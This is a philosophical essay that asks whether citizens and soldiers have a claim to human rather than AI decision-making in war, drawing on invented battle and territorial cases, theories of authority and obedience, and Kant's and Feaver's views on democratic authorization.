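# Whether Citizens and Soldiers Have a Claim to Human Judgment in Decisions That Risk Their Lives

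## The question and the terms it needs

A claim to human judgment in war is a moral claim that people might hold against those who govern or command them, to have a human being make the decisions that put their lives at risk. Most objections to military AI rest on the fear that machines will decide badly, misreading a radar track or escalating a crisis that a person would have let pass. A harder question arises if an AI system plans wars better than generals and cabinets do, so that a country that followed it would lose fewer people. Defenders of the claim hold that the soldiers and citizens at risk would still have a complaint if no human made the decision, and they appeal to democracy, accountability or respect for persons. Critics answer that such arguments value the standing of leaders above the lives of the people they endanger. The dispute belongs to political philosophy and the ethics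 of war. It is closely related to a debate in administrative law, where scholars and governments discuss a right to a human decision on matters such as loans and court rulings.

### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are inventions, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

In Case A, 10,000 soldiers must relieve a besieged city. Their staff officers produce a plan with 400 expected deaths, and an AI system produces one with 300 and an equal chance of success. The number of expected deaths is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. A plan with an 80 per cent chance of 250 dead and a 20 per cent chance of 1,000 dead has 200 + 200 = 400 expected deaths, although neither outcome is a toll of 400. If both plans spread the danger evenly, each soldier faces a 4 per cent chance of death under the staff's plan and a 3 per cent chance under the AI's.

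Case B concerns the resort to force, the political decision to start, join or continue a war, as opposed to decisions about how to fight it. An enemy demands a province. Fighting would keep the province but lead to 2,000 expected deaths among soldiers and citizens. The AI recommends a settlement that gives up the province, with 200 expected deaths.

Everyone in Case A wants the city relieved with as few dead as possible, and the AI's plan serves that goal better. Real plans would also differ in other respects, such as how many of the city's inhabitants die in the fighting, but Case A assumes that these are equal. In Case B, even perfect forecasts of both death tolls would not settle the matter, because people in the country disagree about what the province is worth. Giving it up would put its inhabitants under foreign rule and may invite another demand. Settling saves 1,800 expected lives.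 Given the same forecasts, the AI will recommend settling if someone has set it to value the province at 1,000 lives and fighting if they have set the value at 2,500, without making a mistake in either case. If parliament had already voted that the province was worth at most 1,000 lives, Case B would look much more like Case A.

So "superior AI strategist" should be defined narrowly, as a system whose plans reliably achieve the goals people set for it with fewer expected deaths than human plans. Superiority in this sense doesn't include expertise about which goals to have. Existing tests of military AI mostly measure Case A skills. According to *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decision-making, evaluators rely mostly on traditional measures of tactical success, and a system that optimises purely for enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating the fallacies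 of past wars of attrition.

### What a claim is

If a person has a claim to something, somebody owes it to them, and failing to provide it wrongs them, beyond any bad outcome it causes. The standard vocabulary comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his four elements of rights as the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity. I have a privilege to do something if I have no duty not to do it, and I have a claim that you do something if you owe me a duty to do it.

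In Case A, if the cabinet violates a claim to human judgment by handing the decision to the AI, it wrongs all 10,000 soldiers, including the 9,700 or so who come home, because it denies all of them a human decision. The soldiers plausibly also have a claim that their commanders not waste their lives, and a commander who insists on the staff's plan when it is expected to cause 100 more deaths seems to violate that claim.

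Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, argues that the term "claim right" can be read in several ways and does not pick out one distinctive moral position. Her doubt is a good reason to specify who holds the claim to human judgment, against whom, what it entitles them to, and how strong it is.

Volunteers agreed to obey orders, and so arguably accepted whatever method of planning their army uses, but someone who enlisted under human generals did not obviously agree to a machine's plans. Conscripts did not agree to serve, and the fact that the state forces the risk on them seems to strengthen whatever it owes them. Citizens at home, some of whom die in Case B, bear part of the danger, and the cabinet decides in their name. Foreign civilians in the army's path neither joined it nor elected the cabinet, so an argument from democracy gives them little support. An argument from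 respect for persons, if it works, should cover them as fully as anyone.

The claim must also be against someone. A soldier in Case A might have a claim against the general who adopts the plan, the ministers who told the general to use the AI, or the state as a whole. On the ordinary view that machines have no duties, his complaint would be that people with a duty to decide handed the decision to the AI, not that the AI wronged him by planning.

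There is more room for disagreement about what the claim entitles people to. It might require that a human decide, weighing the alternatives and choosing among them. It might require only that a human approve the AI's plan, with the power to refuse it, or that a human answer for the decision, explaining it afterwards and taking the blame if it was wrong. A general who signs the AI's plan after ten seconds has approved it but hardly decided anything, and a minister who resigns over a plan she never saw has answered for it without deciding on it or approving it.

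The number of expected deaths depends on which of these versions is chosen. A human who decides can choose the AI's plan, as a sensible general would in Case A, and this adds no expected deaths. More people are expected to die if the claim requires human officers to draw up the plan themselves, which adds 100 deaths, or if humans with the last word sometimes reject the better plan. Suppose commanders in situations exactly like Case A overruled the AI one time in five and used the staff's plan instead (this rate is also invented). The average toll would be 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 400 = 320, which is 20 more expected deaths per battle than if they always followed the AI's plan.

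Some holders may want to waive the claim, releasing others from what they owe under it. In Hohfeld's terms, they would be using a power that comes with the claim. Waiver looks simple for a single volunteer, who could sign a paper allowing her commanders to plan with whatever brings most people home. But the army in Case A will carry out one plan for everyone. If 9,990 soldiers waive and ten refuse, either the ten can impose the worse plan on the rest or their refusal does not affect what happens to them. A conscript's waiver raises a further doubt, since he signs while the state is compelling him to serve. Perhaps nobody can waive the claim at all. Many people think a person cannot sign away the claim not to be a slave, and a defender who sees human decision as a matter of equal standing might say something similar about this claim.

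The claim's plausibility depends heavily on how firm it is. An absolute claim holds however many lives are lost, so it would require a human plan with 5,000 expected deaths over an AI plan with 300, which is very hard to accept. A pro tanto claim has weight, but saving enough lives can outweigh it. This version is easier to believe but much less definite, and its defenders have to say roughly how many lives are enough. Even when outweighed, a pro tanto claim can leave an obligation. Someone who breaks a promise in order to rescue a drowning child still owes the other person an explanation, and a government that follows the AI to save lives might owe its soldiers at least that.

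### Reasons that depend on results and reasons that do not

A reason for having humans decide is instrumental if it depends on the results. For example, an officer may catch a false report that a machine would pass on, and a minister who fears dismissal may take more care. A non-instrumental reason would still hold if human decisions were no better than the machine's, or somewhat worse. The claim to human judgment is hardest to defend when humans do worse than the machine even after every instrumental benefit has been counted. The 300 expected deaths in Case A already include the chance that the enemy has hacked the system and the chance of errors that an officer would have noticed.

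The same fact can supply both kinds of reason, so they are easy to confuse. Erskine and Miller (2026) note in *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war, that a state may act on the output of an opaque machine-learning system and then be unable to explain or defend what it did. The objection to this is instrumental insofar as opacity hides mistakes, and it weakens as the system's record improves. But a better record does not answer the objection that a state owes its citizens an explanation when it sends them to war.

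The idea that people should have a human decision in civil matters has wide official support. *The right to human decision*, a paper on its law and ethics, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version of it, typically review by a person with final authority. The reasons for it are more contested. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the legal scholar Aziz Huq found none of the possible justifications adequate. He thinks people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that people are more inclined to require a human as the stakes rise, given significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields, in which she includes national security.

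Applied to Case A, Huq's proposal would give the soldiers a claim to the plan with 300 expected deaths, not to human judgment. A general who refused that plan for the sake of human judgment would wrong them. The proposal gives less guidance in Case B, where nobody can say which decision is better without first saying how much the province matters. To answer Huq in Case A, a defender of the claim to human judgment needs a non-instrumental premise, which the arguments from democratic authorization, accountability and respect for persons are meant to supply. Whether better judgment would by itself give the AI, or those who follow it, a right to command is a separate question that depends on the conditions of authority.

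### AI in war planning in 2026

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. In automated self-defence, a system calculates a response and carries it out on its own, and that response amounts to starting a war. This could happen when autonomous underwater vehicles from rival navies meet and escalate, or when software answers a cyber attack. No human decides at the moment of action, although people may have approved the system's rules in advance. In decision support, the system predicts or recommends and humans make the final decision. Cases A and B are decision support so long as a general or a cabinet acts on the AI's plan. A human is always present but may contribute very little. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders' role could shrink to endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor audit. This worry applies even to nuclear weapons, over which several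 states have promised to keep human control.

They also concede that a direct role for AI in decisions to resort to force is still speculative, though they think it is imminent, and note that AI already has an indirect role through intelligence analysis. AI is in regular use for planning how to fight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while humans still select the targets.

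An incident from the same conflict shows how intelligence work can come close to a decision on war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, which cites four anonymous sources, that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because intelligence wrongly indicated that it carried components related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. According to NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying information, found the error and called off the operation. The incident is a strong instrumental argument for human checks on present systems, but that argument doesn't apply to the hard case, which assumes a system that no longer needs them.

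How close real systems come to that assumption depends on the measure. The best-known figures come from DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in 2025 with Canadian and British partners. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that the best of them reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity". Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. Viability means that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. It does not measure victory or loss of life. The combat was simulated, and people had to add the effects of weather by hand. War on the Rocks adds that the 97 per cent belonged to a single vendor that had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand. In an earlier round of the experiments, according to Breaking Defense (2025), AI generated plans about 400 times faster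 than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked.

There is less evidence on strategy, and it is less favorable to AI. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models playing out a US-China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are now several generations old. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI's help, but that is evidence more about the choice of air power than about the quality of the planning. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, sees a risk that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them and make them seem objective. A cabinet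 in Case B that already wanted to settle, or to fight, could then mistake its own preference for the system's finding.

No existing system, then, has demonstrated the superiority that the hard case assumes. That superiority would require accurate forecasts, data the enemy has not poisoned, and a system that pursues the goal its users gave it. Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General, summarises work by the law professor Ashley Deeks on how AI could wrongly start a war through poor training, data corrupted by another state, or two AI systems interacting in ways nobody intended.

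A military could in principle gather evidence for Case A by comparing AI and human plans over many operations and exercises. Evidence for Case B is much harder to gather, because wars are rare and nobody observes the war that a settlement avoided. Someone who doubts that any forecast of 2,000 deaths against 200 could be trusted can still accept it for the sake of argument, since citizens who believed both numbers would still disagree about the province.

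## Superior judgment, the right to command and the soldier's duty to obey

Knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to command. Suppose a retired general watches the relief of the city in Case A from a hotel balcony and sees a better route than the one the army is taking. The commander would do well to listen to him, but no soldier has a duty to obey him. Authority is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply, and someone can be likely to be correct without having that right. The American philosopher David Estlund called the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises the same objection to letting a superintelligent system govern. The superior AI strategist may likewise have no right to command, however good its plans are.

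### Why expertise does not make a boss

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), Estlund grants that some people are better than others at working out what a country should do. But a state that gave them power for that reason would have to identify them, and reasonable citizens will disagree about who they are. Some Catholics would name the Pope and his advisers, while a follower of John Stuart Mill would name the highly educated. Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He thinks no ranking of people by wisdom can meet that standard, so he rejects epistocracy, his term for rule by the knowers. In his view, democratic procedures can tend towards good decisions without anyone having to settle who is wiser than whom.

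A superior AI strategist weakens this argument in Case A. A long public record could show whether its plans lose fewer soldiers, and a citizen who rejected a good enough record might no longer count as reasonable on that point. It is much harder to imagine a record that would show who is wise about the worth of a province. In Case B, people who want to fight and people who want to settle would each call a system wise if it shared their view of what the province is worth, so the argument still applies in full.

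Even in Case A, the commander is still free to use the AI. Estlund denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule, but a general whom the government has lawfully appointed can follow the better plan on his own authority, just as he could have taken advice from the balcony.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of authority that an AI has a better chance of passing. On his "service conception", an authority gains the right to command by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Parry's *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War* (2017) applies this idea to armies.

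According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. A commander does this when he avoids a mined road because his soldiers have reason to stay alive, but not when he sends them down it to reach the city before a rival general.

The usual ground for legitimacy is the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is legitimate when its subjects are likely to follow their own reasons better by accepting its orders as binding than by acting directly on those reasons. Parry writes that this can happen because the authority knows more than its subjects, or because it gets them to act together when each of them, however wise, would have chosen a different course.

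Pre-emption means that an order replaces the reasons the commander was supposed to weigh, rather than giving the soldier one more reason to weigh alongside them. Suppose a soldier judges correctly 60 per cent of the time and his commander 80 per cent. A soldier who obeys only when he agrees acts as he would have with no commander, so he is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. For the same reason, an order can bind him even when it is mistaken. Parry makes an exception for "clear" mistakes, which a subject can spot without repeating the commander's reasoning. Examples are an order that fits no plausible reading of the known facts and an order from someone whom the soldier has good evidence to think a liar.

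Raz's later statements of the theory add an independence condition. Some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly, and nobody gains authority over them by being the better judge. For example, a matchmaker with an excellent record does not gain a right to choose someone's husband.

### Case A by Raz's test

The AI seems to qualify in Case A. The soldiers have reason to relieve the city and to stay alive, and the army set the system exactly those goals. A private acting alone would have no plan for 10,000 people, so he does better by following the staff's plan and better still by following the AI's. The general is also subject to the AI's authority, since he meets his duty to spare his soldiers better by deferring to it than by relying on his staff. Pre-emption implies that he should stop reopening the question, since more people die if he overrules the system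 even occasionally.

Someone may have this kind of authority over one subject but not another, or over one person but not another who knows more. So an AI that has authority over how to relieve a besieged city does not thereby have authority over whether to give up a province, because its superior judgment does not extend to what the province is worth.

A further difficulty, even in Case A, is that an authority issues commands, and the system has only produced a plan. A soldier who carried it out while the rest of the army followed the staff's plan would end up alone at a different bridge. The AI supplies the knowledge, but it takes the general's order to get everyone to follow the same plan. On Raz's account, the AI may therefore have authority over the general, or something close to it, while the soldiers still take their orders from him.

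The independence condition might block even this. A defender of human judgment could say that sending people to their deaths is a matter to decide for oneself, even if that means deciding less accurately. But the private in Case A chooses neither the staff's route nor the AI's, so he loses no independence when the general changes advisers. The general does lose some, but his interest in making up his own mind is a poor reason to accept 100 expected deaths. If anyone's independence is at stake, it must be that of the whole community in whose name the army fights.

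Peoples do seem to have an interest of this kind. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, holds that the right of self-determination belongs primarily to political communities, not to states or their institutions. A community may decide not to resist a conqueror, and someone who fought on its behalf anyway would violate its right to make that decision. A machine that signed away the province in Case B because settling had fewer expected deaths would seem to violate the same right. The "right to be wrong" that some theorists grant to elected civilians rests on a similar idea. This reading of independence gives little support to a claim to human judgment in Case A, because the public left the choice of route to professionals long before there was any AI. A people that votes to have its generals use the best available planner has exercised its independence.

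It is also unclear who "the people as a whole" are. Parry starts with a case of individual defence. If Angela attacks Vicky, and Vicky competently refuses Rachel's help, it seems wrong for Rachel to defend her anyway. Perhaps a war similarly needs the consent of those on whose behalf an army fights it. In Case B they could be the inhabitants of the province or all the citizens, and neighbours who would have to take in refugees may deserve a say as well. The majority view in one of these groups may be a minority view in another. It is also not obvious that a majority should prevail. Parry imagines ten hostages under torture, eight of whom refuse rescue because they are committed to nonviolence, and he thinks a rescuer may still act for the other two.

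He suggests that wars may differ from the hostage case. They are often fought to defend things that people hold collectively, such as territory and political independence, and they endanger the people they are meant to protect. Both are true of Case B, so a collective decision has a stronger claim to count there than in the hostage case. An AI might predict the result of a vote on the settlement very accurately, but its prediction would not be a vote, just as a correct prediction that Vicky would accept help is not her acceptance. A prediction may have to suffice when she is unconscious, and perhaps when a country has only minutes to decide.

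### Checking a far superior planner

Applying Raz's test requires someone who can compare how people would do with and without the authority. Rost argues that nobody could do this if the authority were far more capable than its subjects. Its actions might change the world so much that people could no longer tell how things would have gone without it. It could also foresee and shape the measures by which they judge its record, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. Rost still thinks Raz's account offers the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI in government, but one that gets harder as the gap in ability grows.

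Not all of this applies to planning a battle. It is easier to count deaths and captured bridges than to measure good government, and Rost concedes that people routinely evaluate central banks even though the banks change the conditions on which their performance depends.

A more ordinary obstacle is that battles are few. Suppose the staff's toll in Case A is usually 250 dead and occasionally 1,000, as in the earlier example of expected deaths. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary around the average, is then 300. Suppose the AI's tolls vary just as widely around an average of 300. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce. An army that assigned its battles to the two planners at random would need 72 under each before the gap of 100 was twice its standard error. Few wars offer 144 comparable battles,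 so the army would have to rely on exercises and simulations, where a system built to score well, or a company that wants to sell it, can more easily influence the result.

These are good reasons to distrust claims of superiority for real systems, but they do not address the hard case. They also apply to human generals, since nobody observes how a war would have gone under a different one. Rost answers with the example of a judge who writes a 200-page opinion, which a diligent citizen can work through because the two have the same kind of mind. That is a reason to prefer human reasoning where people can examine it, but war cabinets mostly meet in secret.

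### The duty to obey a mistaken order

Soldiers take orders from officers, whatever produced the plan. Their duty to obey is hardest to defend when the order is wrong, and philosophers have mostly studied the extreme case of an order to fight in an unjust war. Obeying it means killing people who have done nothing to lose their right to live. Renzo thinks obedience is easier to justify when the people harmed by the mistake are subject to the authority that made it, as the soldiers in Case A would be if their general chose a plan that put more of their lives at risk.

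Before turning to the soldier, Estlund considers a jailer called Jason, who has followed a convict's trial on television and knows that the jury got it wrong. The trial was fair and the jurors did their honest best. Jason could let the man escape without anyone finding out that he did it on purpose. Estlund thinks Jason must still jail him, after any protest Jason is entitled to make, because a responsible process has already dealt with the question of guilt. He then imagines a different process, in which citizens, including the defendant, vote on whom they would like to see in jail. This procedure might be perfectly fair, but it would not be designed to find out who was guilty, so Jason would have no duty to carry out its verdicts.

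Estlund thinks that a soldier ordered to fight in an unjust war must likewise obey if the war is an honest mistake, meaning that the decision came out of a legitimate political process with a real, publicly evident tendency to lead only to just wars. He thinks this requires a democracy with open and adversarial debate. Official deception or a great imbalance of power in favour of those eager for war would be a reason to doubt that a country meets the standard. Soldiers' dissent matters to the process because they may know things that the public needs to hear before it decides.

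The mistake must also stay within limits. An order that is "not even close" to just, or that rests on a wholly unreasonable view of the facts, is not binding. Estlund applies these conditions to the 2003 Iraq war. A soldier with good reason to think that Iraq was no threat would still have had a duty to fight if the American process met the standard and the government's error was not too unreasonable. If he thought the government's case irrational or dishonest, he might have been free to refuse, or even obliged to.

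In *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2018) defends a similar duty on different grounds. Legitimate states allow people to live together in safety, and they can do this only if their orders bind people who disagree with them. So a soldier whose legitimate state orders him in good faith to fight has a pro tanto duty to obey, even if the war is unjust. Renzo compares the state's authority over the soldier to a doctor's authority over a nurse. The doctor has no authority to make the nurse sing for her, but she can oblige him to give a patient a pill that she reasonably believes will help, even if it turns out to be fatal.

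Renzo disagrees with Raz about what the nurse may do if he has strong evidence that the pill will kill. Raz's account of pre-emption seems to leave the nurse no room to act on that evidence. Renzo treats an order as creating a presumption, like the presumption of innocence in a criminal court. The nurse may weigh the reasons against obeying once he is justified in believing that the order is a mistake and is sufficiently confident about it. A soldier who falls short of that threshold must obey, but for one who passes it, the duty not to kill innocent people will normally outweigh the reasons to obey.

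The American philosopher Jeff McMahan finds this hard to believe. He leads the "revisionists", who judge killing in war by the same principles as killing between private persons, and he calls the supposed effect of political ties moral alchemy. He doubts that an arrangement some people make among themselves could give them a right to kill someone outside it. He thinks a soldier in doubt should presume that he must not fight. Renzo answers that outsiders benefit too, as Swedes do when the Danish state's good-faith decisions constrain the Danes, who might otherwise make war on Sweden as they pleased.

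The legal philosopher Victor Tadros denies that commanders have any genuine authority over soldiers. An order can change what a soldier ought to do, for example by ensuring that everyone else will cross the river at dawn. But the soldier's reason to cross is then that the others will be crossing, and the order matters only because it brought that about.

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, defends authority against the revisionists but objects that Renzo's threshold depends on how sure the soldier is and not on how terrible the order would be. If obeying would help bring about the collapse of civilization, it seems absurd to require extra confidence before the soldier may refuse. In his reply the same year, Renzo argues that disobedience can be just as catastrophic. If soldiers could ignore any order they had some reason to think monstrous, a state could not count on them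 in a war needed to prevent the collapse.

Estlund then imagines a war in which Crushia invades Nukraine with a million soldiers, most of them forced to fight, who kill or severely injure 450,000 people. That is 0.45 victims per soldier over the whole war, so at any given moment hardly any of the soldiers are about to harm someone. If only preventing death and injury could justify killing them, Nukraine would more or less have to surrender, which many people find very hard to accept. Estlund adds that a vigilante may well have no right to kill the same soldiers in defence of the country's independence. If so, the official command makes a moral difference.

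Renzo agrees that countries may fight for their independence but denies that obedience explains why. A lawful order may be a precondition for fighting without being a reason to fight, just as being 18 is a precondition for drinking alcohol in many countries but not a reason to drink. Invaders attack people's deep interest in governing themselves, a harm that can weigh against lives. Disobedience in itself leaves nobody worse off, so obedience has no such weight of its own.

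Renzo seems to have the stronger argument here. If obedience to the proper chain of command were valuable in itself, an army might have a reason to sacrifice lives to preserve it. On Renzo's view, soldiers have a duty to obey because legitimate institutions do something necessary for people. This gives no reason to want human command for its own sake.

### When the order starts with a machine

These conditions do not require the person who gives an order to have thought of it. Jason would still have his duty if the jury had relied on a laboratory's DNA match, provided that the court had vetted the laboratory carefully. A nurse is just as bound to follow a doctor's order when the doctor worked out the dose with a computer program. So a soldier in Case A seems to have the same duty to obey whether his general adopts the AI's plan or the staff's.

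The AI might even weaken the authority of humans who ignore it. One of the conditions that Estlund says favour authority is that the commanders have considered any significant evidence available to the soldier. He is discussing the justice of the war, but the condition also fits the conduct of a battle. Suppose the soldiers know about the AI's plan, and the general orders the staff's plan because he dislikes machines. He knows that his plan is expected to cause 100 more deaths, so he has not made an honest mistake. His order may still bind, since armies depend on obedience and 400 expected deaths is perhaps not outrageously far from 300. But its authority is less secure than that of an order to follow the AI.

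It is harder to show that a soldier has a duty to obey when no officer stands between the soldier and the system. Renzo reports an argument by Tadros, who imagines a machine that picks coordination points at random for people who have agreed to abide by them. They succeed in acting together even though the machine has no authority and issues no orders, so Tadros concludes that coordination does not require authority. Renzo objects that the agreement has already solved the problem, and that real coordination problems arise where people have not agreed.

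On either view, the machine itself creates no duty. Soldiers follow it because they have agreed to, because someone with a right to command has told them to, or because it would be dangerous not to march with everyone else. If parliament made the system's outputs binding on the army by law, the duty would come from that law. Renzo's requirement of good faith would then apply to the legislators and to the officers who kept the system running, since it is doubtful that a program can knowingly order an injustice or honestly try to avoid one. To meet Estlund's requirement of contestation, the army would need a person, or at least an office, with the power to change an order after hearing a soldier's objection.

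The better a strategist's record, the less often a private could be justified in thinking it wrong, so on Renzo's view he would almost always have to obey a superior strategist. On Parry's view, he would be free to disobey only when he could see an error without redoing the planning. McMahan's presumption weighs against obeying, because a soldier who cannot follow the case for a war lacks grounds for thinking it just. This matters little in Case A, where nobody disputes the cause, but it matters a great deal if the same system advises on which wars to start, because Estlund relies partly on dissenting soldiers to help the public avoid unjust wars.

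### What volunteers promised and conscripts did not

Consent might seem to make much of this theory unnecessary. Estlund assumes that his soldiers volunteered, and suggests imagining that they gave informed consent to their superiors' rule. In the United States, recruits swear to obey the orders of the president and of the officers appointed over them, in accordance with regulations and military law. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which Estlund quotes, covers disobedience to lawful general orders and to other lawful orders "issued by any member of the armed forces". This wording assumes human superiors but does not specify how they must decide. Within the law, a recruit promises to obey a general whether he has consulted his staff, a computer or an astrologer. But she could plausibly argue that she never promised to obey an order from a system with no officer behind it.

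A patient who consents to an operation has arguably not consented to an unsupervised robot performing it if nobody mentioned one, and a soldier who enlisted under human generals might likewise say that she never agreed to follow a machine's plans. But unforeseen facts do not simply cancel a promise. Renzo gives the example of a person who promises to turn on a neighbour's garden irrigation, unaware that the switch will electrocute Mrs Clarke next door. He thinks the promise has force from the start, but that the duty not to kill Mrs Clarke overrides it once the promiser finds out. If the oath works the same way, a soldier who learns that a machine drew up the plan needs a weighty reason to refuse, and it is hard to see how a plan that improves her chances of survival could supply one. An army could remove much of the doubt by telling recruits how it makes its plans and by letting objectors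 leave with due notice, a right that Estlund grants to the jailer.

However, a soldier who consents to obey does not waive her claim to human judgment. An employee who agrees to follow instructions keeps her claim to a safe workplace. Likewise, a recruit can promise to obey and still hold that her commanders owe her a decision of their own.

Conscripts do not freely promise to obey, and an oath taken under threat of prison adds little. Estlund sets conscription aside. Neither Raz's test nor Renzo's duty depends on consent, so either could in principle bind a conscript as firmly as a volunteer. The difference lies in what the state owes the conscript for forcing him into danger. In Case A this favours the AI, because a general would find it hard to explain to a conscript why he had been given a 4 per cent chance of death when 3 per cent was available.

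In Case B the conscript can ask what right anyone has to send him to fight for the province, and he made no free promise that would justify it. The complaint applies to human commanders as well as machines, since both can use soldiers who never chose to serve. A cabinet that sent him to war without asking parliament would also owe him a justification.

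## The argument from democratic authorization

The conscript in Case B wants to know what gives anyone the right to send him to fight for the province. Immanuel Kant asked much the same question in section 55 of his *Doctrine of Right* (February 1797, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*). He wanted to know how a state could have a right to use its subjects' property and endanger their lives in war without letting them decide for themselves whether to march.

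In a passage in Liberty Fund's *Kant believed that citizens must give their free consent via their representatives*, Kant first describes how he suspects monarchs justify sending their subjects to war. People may eat the potatoes they grow and slaughter the animals they breed, because these exist in such numbers only through human labour. A monarch might think that his subjects are likewise mostly his own product, so he may lead them to war as if he were taking them hunting. Kant accepts the principle for animals but rejects it for people, because citizens share in making the state's laws and are ends in themselves, not merely means for others. The state may therefore demand such dangerous service only if citizens consent through their representatives, both to war in general and to "every separate declaration of war."

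For Kant, citizens have a claim to a procedure for authorizing war, but no individual veto. A citizen whose representative voted against a war still has to fight in it. The claim also does not depend on how the war goes. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant objects to a state hiring out its troops to fight an enemy that is not its own, because the ruler then treats his subjects as objects to be "used up at will". This objection would apply even if all the soldiers came home.

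A defender of human judgment can turn this into an argument about AI:

1. A state that goes to war uses its citizens' lives and property.
2. Citizens do not belong to the state. They are members who share in making its laws, and the state may use them in this way only with their assent.
3. They give that assent through representatives, separately for each war.
4. An AI system is not their representative, and its prediction of what they would choose is not their assent.
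5. So a state that goes to war because an AI has decided on it, without a vote of the representatives, wrongs its citizens, even if the AI decided well.

The conclusion lets a legislature read the AI's forecasts and do whatever the AI recommends, provided that the legislature votes. It also has an odd gap in Case B, where the AI recommends giving up the province. That would send nobody to war, so an AI that did it without asking parliament would not be using citizens in the way that worried Kant. To object, a defender has to rely on the idea that citizens share in making the laws. The settlement would put the province's inhabitants under another government, and Kant also denied that one state could inherit another. On this broader reading, citizens have a claim to be consulted about who will govern them, whether the decision brings war or peace.

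### From voter to soldier

In a democracy, assent passes down a chain that Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, describes as nested delegation. The public delegates the authority to govern, and the government delegates to the armed forces the authority to provide security by force. If the country in Case B fights, voters have elected a legislature, the legislature votes for the war, the executive directs it, a commander gives the orders and a soldier carries them out. A link holds as long as the person there received the power to decide from the link above and can lose it. Although a soldier never voted for his captain, he can trace the captain's power back to people he could vote for or against.

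An AI that drafts a plan for the commander leaves all of this in place, because the commander still gives the order. Software that sent orders straight to the troops would break the chain between commander and soldier if no officer had given it that power or could take it away. Automated self-defence, in which a system responds to an attack and starts a war, is harder to classify. If the legislature approved the system's rules, soldiers can trace the war to that approval, though the legislature never voted on the war itself.

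The most serious break in the chain of authorization would come at the top, if the AI's decision replaced the legislature's vote in Case B. The executive, the commander and the soldier might all do their jobs properly, but they would be carrying out a decision that no voter had a part in.

### Why elected civilians may be wrong

Democracies already have advisers who know more than the people entitled to decide. Generals, for example, usually understand war better than ministers do. The American political scientist Peter Feaver nevertheless holds that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". Maurer (2025), a law professor and former army lawyer, explains in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* that this means the civilians' policy prevails even when it is mistaken or nakedly partisan, and even when officers have advised against it based on their experience.

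Samuel Huntington, whose work in the 1950s shaped the study of civil-military relations, reached a similar rule for a different reason. He thought a soldier who knows that a war could lead to national catastrophe should give his opinion and then make the best of the situation, because he has to accept the statesman's superior political wisdom as a fact. That reason would not hold if an AI had more political wisdom than the statesman, but Feaver's position would still hold, because he thinks civilians are rightfully in charge even when they are less expert.

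Liang's *Celebrating the Civilian's Right to be Wrong on Military Matters* explains the reasoning behind Feaver's principle. Officers are experts in security, whereas voters choose officials to weigh security against other public goods. One of Liang's examples is the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. A commander would rather not have foreign aircraft overhead, but intelligence officers gain from the flights, and the European members strongly supported the treaty. Military expertise alone cannot settle how much each of these matters. Liang adds that officials must be free to gamble with the nation's security, and that other elected officials or the voters should punish them if the gamble fails.

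Former US defense secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the principle in an open letter, *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022). Mediaite quotes them as saying that civilian leaders may insist on a policy "that proves, in hindsight, to have been a mistake", and that the military must carry out civilian directives if they are legal. *Let's Stop Being Cavalier About Civilian Control of the Military* (Feaver and Flournoy, 2022) called the letter a remarkable consensus, although surveys find many Americans more willing to let officers decide.

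If a general who knows better than the cabinet may not overrule it, then a machine that knows better plausibly may not either. The analogy is imperfect, partly because civilian control also rests on the fear that an army strong enough to protect a country could seize power in it. That fear does not apply to a system that only draws up plans, because it has no troops.

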